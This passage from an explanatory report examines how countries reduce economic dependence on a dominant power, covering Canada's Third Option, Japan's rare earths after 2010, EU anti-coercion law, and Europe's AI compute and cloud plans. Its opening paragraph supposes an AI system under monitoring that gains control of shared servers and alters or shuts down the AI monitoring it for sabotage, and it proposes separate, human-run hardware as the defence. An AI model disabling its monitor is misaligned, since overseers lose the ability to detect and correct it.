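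AI systems might also be too dependent to check one another. Suppose a company uses one AI system to monitor another for signs of sabotage, and both run on servers that the monitored system has learned to control. The monitored system could then alter the monitor or shut it down. Running the monitor on separate computers, managed by different people, would avoid this weakness. The people in charge would still need to be able to switch off both systems.

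## Programmes to reduce dependence on a leading power

In June 2026 the EU asked Washington for guaranteed access to American AI models and didn't get it. A government without such a guarantee can still try to make a cutoff less harmful or less likely. It can find more suppliers, produce the goods at home, stockpile them, or agree with other countries to retaliate together. Canada tried to loosen its economic ties to the United States in the 1970s and mostly failed. Japan has had more success since 2010 in reducing its reliance on Chinese rare earths, but much less for the elements that are hardest to replace.

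### What the four tools cost

Suppose a country buys $1 billion of a metal each year, all of it from one dominant power.

| Tool | What the country does | Yearly cost | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More suppliers | Buys half elsewhere, at a 10% higher price | $50 million | Half its supply survives a cutoff |
| Home production | Makes half itself, at a 40% higher cost | $200 million | The same, and no foreign government can interrupt it |
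| Stockpile | Stores six months' supply, with interest and storage costing 6% | $30 million | Its full supply, for six months |
| Joint retaliation | Agrees with partners to restrict trade together | Little until it retaliates | A cutoff becomes less likely, but there is no spare metal |

A stockpile is the cheapest of these measures, but it runs out, so it is most useful when the country could find new suppliers within six months. Adding suppliers helps only if they are not under the same government's control. Domestic production can create a new dependence on foreign machinery. Joint retaliation raises prices in the countries that impose it, including those not involved in the original dispute, so each partner has a reason to leave retaliation to the others.

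### Why firms protect themselves too little

A firm compares the cost of a safer supplier with its own losses from a cutoff, and ignores most of the losses to everyone else. Suppose a carmaker could pay $10 million a year more for a safer source of magnets. Each year there is a 5% chance of a cutoff that would cost the carmaker $100 million and its workers and other suppliers another $150 million. The carmaker's expected loss is $5 million a year, so it keeps the cheaper magnets. The expected loss to all of them is $12.5 million a year, so the country would be better off if the carmaker switched.

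Competition discourages firms from paying for safer supplies, because a carmaker that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't. Firms may also expect governments to rescue them if supplies are cut off, and European governments spent heavily to help companies when Russia cut off gas. No firm considers how its own purchases add to a foreign power's leverage over its government.

Governments can also spend too much on protection. In another model, Clayton and colleagues found that when countries insulate themselves without coordinating, world trade becomes too fragmented and they lose more of its benefits than necessary. Firms that want subsidies also have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

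### Canada's Third Option

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on many imports and refused to exempt Canada. The surcharge lasted only four months, but it alarmed Canadian ministers, who had expected special treatment. In 1972 the external affairs minister, Mitchell Sharp, published a paper with three options for Canada: keep the relationship with the United States as it was, integrate more closely, or strengthen its own economy and reduce its vulnerability. The government chose the last, which became known as the Third Option.

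Canada set up a state oil company, Petro-Canada, and an agency to screen foreign investment. In 1976 it signed economic cooperation agreements with the European Community and Japan.

| | 1972 | 1980 | 1985 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of Canadian goods exports, about | 69% | 63% | 78% | 87% |

The share fell for a while, partly because the United States was in recession in 1980, but by 1985 it was well above its starting level. The 1976 agreements didn't oblige any European or Japanese company to buy anything. Canadian exporters had a huge market next door, and a 1965 agreement on duty-free trade in cars and parts had already joined the two countries' car industries. In 1985 Canada began to seek a free-trade agreement with the United States, which was close to the option Sharp had rejected.

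The programme did better at reducing foreign ownership than trade dependence, because a government can block a takeover more easily than it can make thousands of exporters give up their best customers. Foreign companies controlled about 37% of the assets of Canada's non-financial companies in 1971 and roughly a quarter by the mid-1980s.

American tariffs reduced the US share of Canadian exports from about 76% in 2024 to about 72% in 2025, a reduction the Third Option failed to achieve. Some of the drop came from lost sales to the United States, which lower the share without making Canada any safer.

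### Japan's rare earths after 2010

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, though China denied ordering an embargo. Japan was buying about 90% of its rare earths from China. The Japanese government set aside about ¥100 billion for foreign mines, recycling, substitutes and stockpiles.

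In March 2011 Japan's state resources agency, now called JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million, mostly as a loan, into the Australian mining company Lynas. Lynas promised Japan about 8,500 tonnes of rare earths a year for ten years. Prices then collapsed, and Lynas struggled to repay. Its Japanese lenders postponed the payments and cut the interest rate, which an ordinary bank might not have done.

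China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell to about 60% by the late 2010s and was still close to that in 2024. The $250 million investment in Lynas is small compared with the $17 billion that the Nomura Research Institute estimated a year-long cutoff would cost Japan. If Lynas's supplies prevented only a tenth of that loss, a 15% chance of one such cutoff would justify the full investment, even if Lynas had repaid nothing.

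But an overall share can hide complete dependence on particular elements. Suppose a country uses 9,500 tonnes of light rare earths, 60% of them Chinese, and 500 tonnes of heavy ones, all Chinese. China's overall share is 62%, yet a cutoff would stop every factory that needs the heavy ones. Japan was in roughly this position. Lynas's mine contains mostly light rare earths, and until 2025 nearly all of Japan's dysprosium and terbium, heavy rare earths that help magnets work at high temperatures, came from China.

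In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, and Suzuki had to stop making one of its car models for lack of parts. That autumn China announced much wider controls in response to new American export rules. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, note that the wider controls also affected many other trading partners, and that China suspended them for a year after President Trump met President Xi. Japan had little say in either decision. When China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, the trade in yttrium oxide almost disappeared.

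Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium and terbium in 2025, after a further Japanese investment in 2023. Japan thus needed about fifteen years to get even a small alternative supply of these elements.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

In 2023 the EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for joint retaliation, partly because of China's pressure on Lithuania. It applies when a foreign government tries to make the EU or a member state change a policy by restricting trade or investment, or threatening to.

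1. The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states decide whether there is coercion, usually within eight to ten weeks. A yes needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to the coercion.
4. If that fails, the Commission can retaliate, subject to another vote by member states' representatives.

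The EU can respond with tariffs or by restricting services, investment, access to public contracts or the protection of intellectual property. The option to restrict services matters in a dispute with the United States, which sells Europe far more digital services than it buys. No single country can veto the response, so a dominant power can't block it by winning over one government.

The EU is not publicly known to have used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. In 2025 it accepted American tariffs of 15% on most of its exports instead. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days. Fear of retaliation may have contributed, but share prices had also fallen and Trump had held talks with NATO's secretary general.

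The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would have been little use against the order that suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. Its first two steps alone can take six months, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. The order also probably didn't meet the legal definition of coercion, because the US government wasn't asking the EU to change a policy.

### Europe's plans for computing power

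On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU wants €10 billion of public money to attract €20 billion of private investment. The smaller sites need at least 75,000 advanced chips each and the larger ones at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Four smaller sites and three larger ones would need at least 600,000 chips in total, or about €50,000 of public and private investment per chip.

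The EU and its member states will buy computing time in advance, which gives investors an assured customer. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists eighteen countries that have agreed to buy jointly. But the only firm EU commitment in July was about €1 billion, which Open Future says member states are expected to match. Most of the rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028.

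The programme is already running late. Bids were originally due on 12 November. Some governments needed more time to commit money, so EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the bidding, moved the deadline for one of the two groups of projects to 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

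On 30 November the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing from under 5% to 15% by 2030. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to act (B.T., *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet*, 2026). *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had set the same target in September. Snabe's plan is not binding, and the Commission is still reviewing it (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

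Europe would have to do much more than triple its capacity to raise its share of the world's AI computing from 5% to the target of 15%, because the world total is also growing. If that total doubles every year, it will be 16 times as large in four years, and Europe would need 48 times its present capacity to reach the target. If the gigafactories doubled Europe's capacity and nobody built anything else there, its share would fall to about 0.6% by then. Private companies will build more, but many of them are American. The €30 billion for the gigafactories, spread over several years, is about 5% of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026 alone.

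### Cloud and procurement rules

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to help triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) reports that the expansion would cost about €200 billion, most of it to come from private investors.

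Governments would also have to assess how exposed their cloud services are to foreign control. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of protection:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Servers are in the EU |
| 2 | The provider can show that it is independent of non-EU countries |
| 3 | Europeans own, control and staff the service |
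| 4 | The whole supply chain is transparent, controlled and free from foreign interference |

An American company could meet the first requirement by building a data centre in Frankfurt, but it would still have to obey American export controls and demands for data. Protection against a cutoff therefore starts at level 2 and depends on how strictly officials judge independence.

Public authorities would also have to consider "Union added value", a non-price criterion, when they buy cloud and AI services. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) notes that the Commission could later require some private companies in essential sectors to assess their providers too. This would address firms' failure to consider the wider harm from a cutoff. The act is still a proposal, however, and member states have weakened similar plans before. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The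 path to digital autonomy* describes how a broad preference for European products in an industrial law was reduced to minimum quotas for particular sectors.

### What would stay foreign

Europe depends on others most for chips. Ceccarelli's July presentation, *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (2026), put the EU's dependence on outside suppliers for AI chips and complete systems at about 100%. A new EU scheme will test up to ten European chip designs, pay a few teams to build full racks, and then buy some for pilot sites. It has about €140 million of EU money, less than 0.5% of the planned investment in gigafactories, and would run for about three and a half years from early 2027. The gigafactories will use mostly American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for their supply, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories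 call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

A gigafactory is more like a stockpile than domestic production, because the US government could block sales of newer chips. If the best chips double in performance every two years, 100,000 chips installed in 2028 will do the work of only 25,000 new ones in 2032.

American companies also dominate the European cloud market. European alternatives are growing but are still much smaller (Euronews, *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?*, 2026).

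Europe has some AI models of its own, mainly from the French company Mistral, but McNeil writes that Mistral has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals. Snabe's plan counts 59 notable models released by American developers in 2025, 35 by Chinese developers and only 2 by European developers, including British ones, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* that some Europeans think one company is too little to build a continent's strategy on.

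The EU and Canada also signed a memorandum on AI cooperation in December 2025. According to Reiners, they are seeking to strengthen their bargaining power together and explore alternatives to American AI. Half a century after the Third Option, Canada is again trying to offset its dependence on the United States with ties to Europe. Sharing research and computing could help both, but neither makes advanced AI chips, so they would still have to get them from elsewhere.

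### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States also has a programme to reduce its dependence on China. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that plan to build AI supply chains together, from minerals to chips and data centres. The EU had joined by the end of June 2026. European companies make equipment the group needs, and Europe also wants more sources of minerals.

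Calcara and Meyers warned in April, before the EU joined Pax Silica, that cooperation with Washington could drift into "managed interdependence", in which the two sides strike one bargain after another and the United States has more leverage in each. The initiative could reduce Europe's dependence on China for minerals without reducing its dependence on the United States for chips and AI models.

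The American AI Exports Program is more openly commercial. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The American government helps chosen groups with financing, export licences and introductions. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- At least 51% of the value of the hardware must be American-made.
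- The models must come from companies that Americans own and control, and no group may use Chinese open-weight models.
- A foreign "national champion" can get an exemption to be the lead supplier of a component, but only in its home country. Mistral could supply the models for a package sold in France, for example, but not for one sold in Germany.

The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July and had not announced any winners by late August. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, says the administration may have no clear plan for the program, or may want to tie other countries more closely to American technology and use access as a bargaining chip. GPPi thinks both explanations are probably partly true.

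Buying chips, cloud and models as a full package from one group could increase a customer's dependence even if nobody planned it, because the customer may have to replace everything when it could have replaced a single part bought separately. Hirschman made the same point about countries that equipped their factories with one supplier's machines.

### Is digital sovereignty a trap?

Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, argued on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the order against Anthropic's models, that countries shouldn't try to build their own AI. Helberg's *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* criticises a United Nations campaign, but the argument applies to Europe too. Helberg says that if forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, they will be copying the same product for markets that are too small, and American companies will have moved on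 by the time they finish. Helberg wants each country to specialise in what it does best and buy the rest from trusted partners, as the United States did when it bought 5G equipment from allies.

In *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty*, Kilcoyne (2026) similarly argues that industrial policy alone can't give Europe its own frontier AI or cloud services on the American scale, and that mutual dependence protects Europe better than isolation.

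Helberg is right that separate national programmes would be wasteful. If forty governments each spent $5 billion, they would spend $200 billion in total and might get forty mediocre models. But that is as good a reason to pool the money as to buy American. Pooling is difficult because every partner wants a share of the work. EuroHPC JU expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, though one enormous site might be cheaper.

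The 5G comparison is weaker. The United States could choose between Swedish, Finnish and South Korean suppliers, whose governments could not easily threaten it. Europeans can choose between several American AI developers, but the US government can give orders to all of them. Mutual dependence also didn't stop Russia from cutting off Europe's gas. Reiners points out that Helberg dismissed sovereignty without addressing why Europeans want it.

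The European reply is that a country can be sovereign without making everything at home. Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms. According to the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), the European debate was until recently evenly divided between experts who wanted to separate from American companies and others, including most governments, who pointed to the lack of European alternatives. Alemanno's goal is more achievable than self-sufficiency, but the definition is vague enough that almost any purchase could count as a chosen dependency. A stricter test would measure how long an essential service could keep running if Washington ended access tomorrow.

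### When such programmes work

| | Time to prepare | Other suppliers | Is the leader's advantage growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports, 1972–85 | No cutoff came | Many buyers, but less profitable | Little changed |
| Japan's light rare earths | About 15 years | A few, with public support | Little changed |
| Japan's heavy rare earths | About 15 years | Almost none until 2025 | Little changed |
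| European gas | Months | Several | No |
| European AI | Unknown | Chinese open-weight models and a few European ones | Probably, in computing power |

Success in reducing dependence seems to depend more on the number of other suppliers than on the time available. Europe replaced most of its Russian gas within about a year because Norway and LNG exporters already had gas to sell. Japan had fifteen years and still couldn't replace China's heavy rare earths, because someone first had to build the refineries. Canada had many possible customers but no emergency that would make exporters accept lower profits.

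Time matters most when a country has to create the alternative itself. If a programme takes four years and there is a 10% chance of a cutoff each year, the chance of a cutoff before it finishes is 34%. Europe's AI gigafactories won't open before 2028, and its experimental chip systems will take until about 2030, so it needs an alternative it can use sooner. Chinese open-weight models are available now, though using them would replace part of Europe's current dependence with dependence on China.

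Many users don't need to catch up with the leading power, even though its growing lead makes catching up harder. The amount of rare earths in a magnet barely changes from year to year, so every new mine permanently reduces the gap. In AI, being behind matters much less for routine office work than for cyber defence, so Europe has a reasonable chance of being able to protect ordinary public services from a cutoff within a few years. It has a much smaller chance of matching the United States in computing power, and its programme shouldn't be judged by whether it meets the 15% target.

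These programmes also need governments to keep funding them after the initial alarm has passed. Japan supported Lynas through years when Chinese rare earths were cheap and easy to get. Most of the public money for Europe's gigafactories is supposed to come from budgets that begin in 2028, more than a year after the suspension of Anthropic's models.
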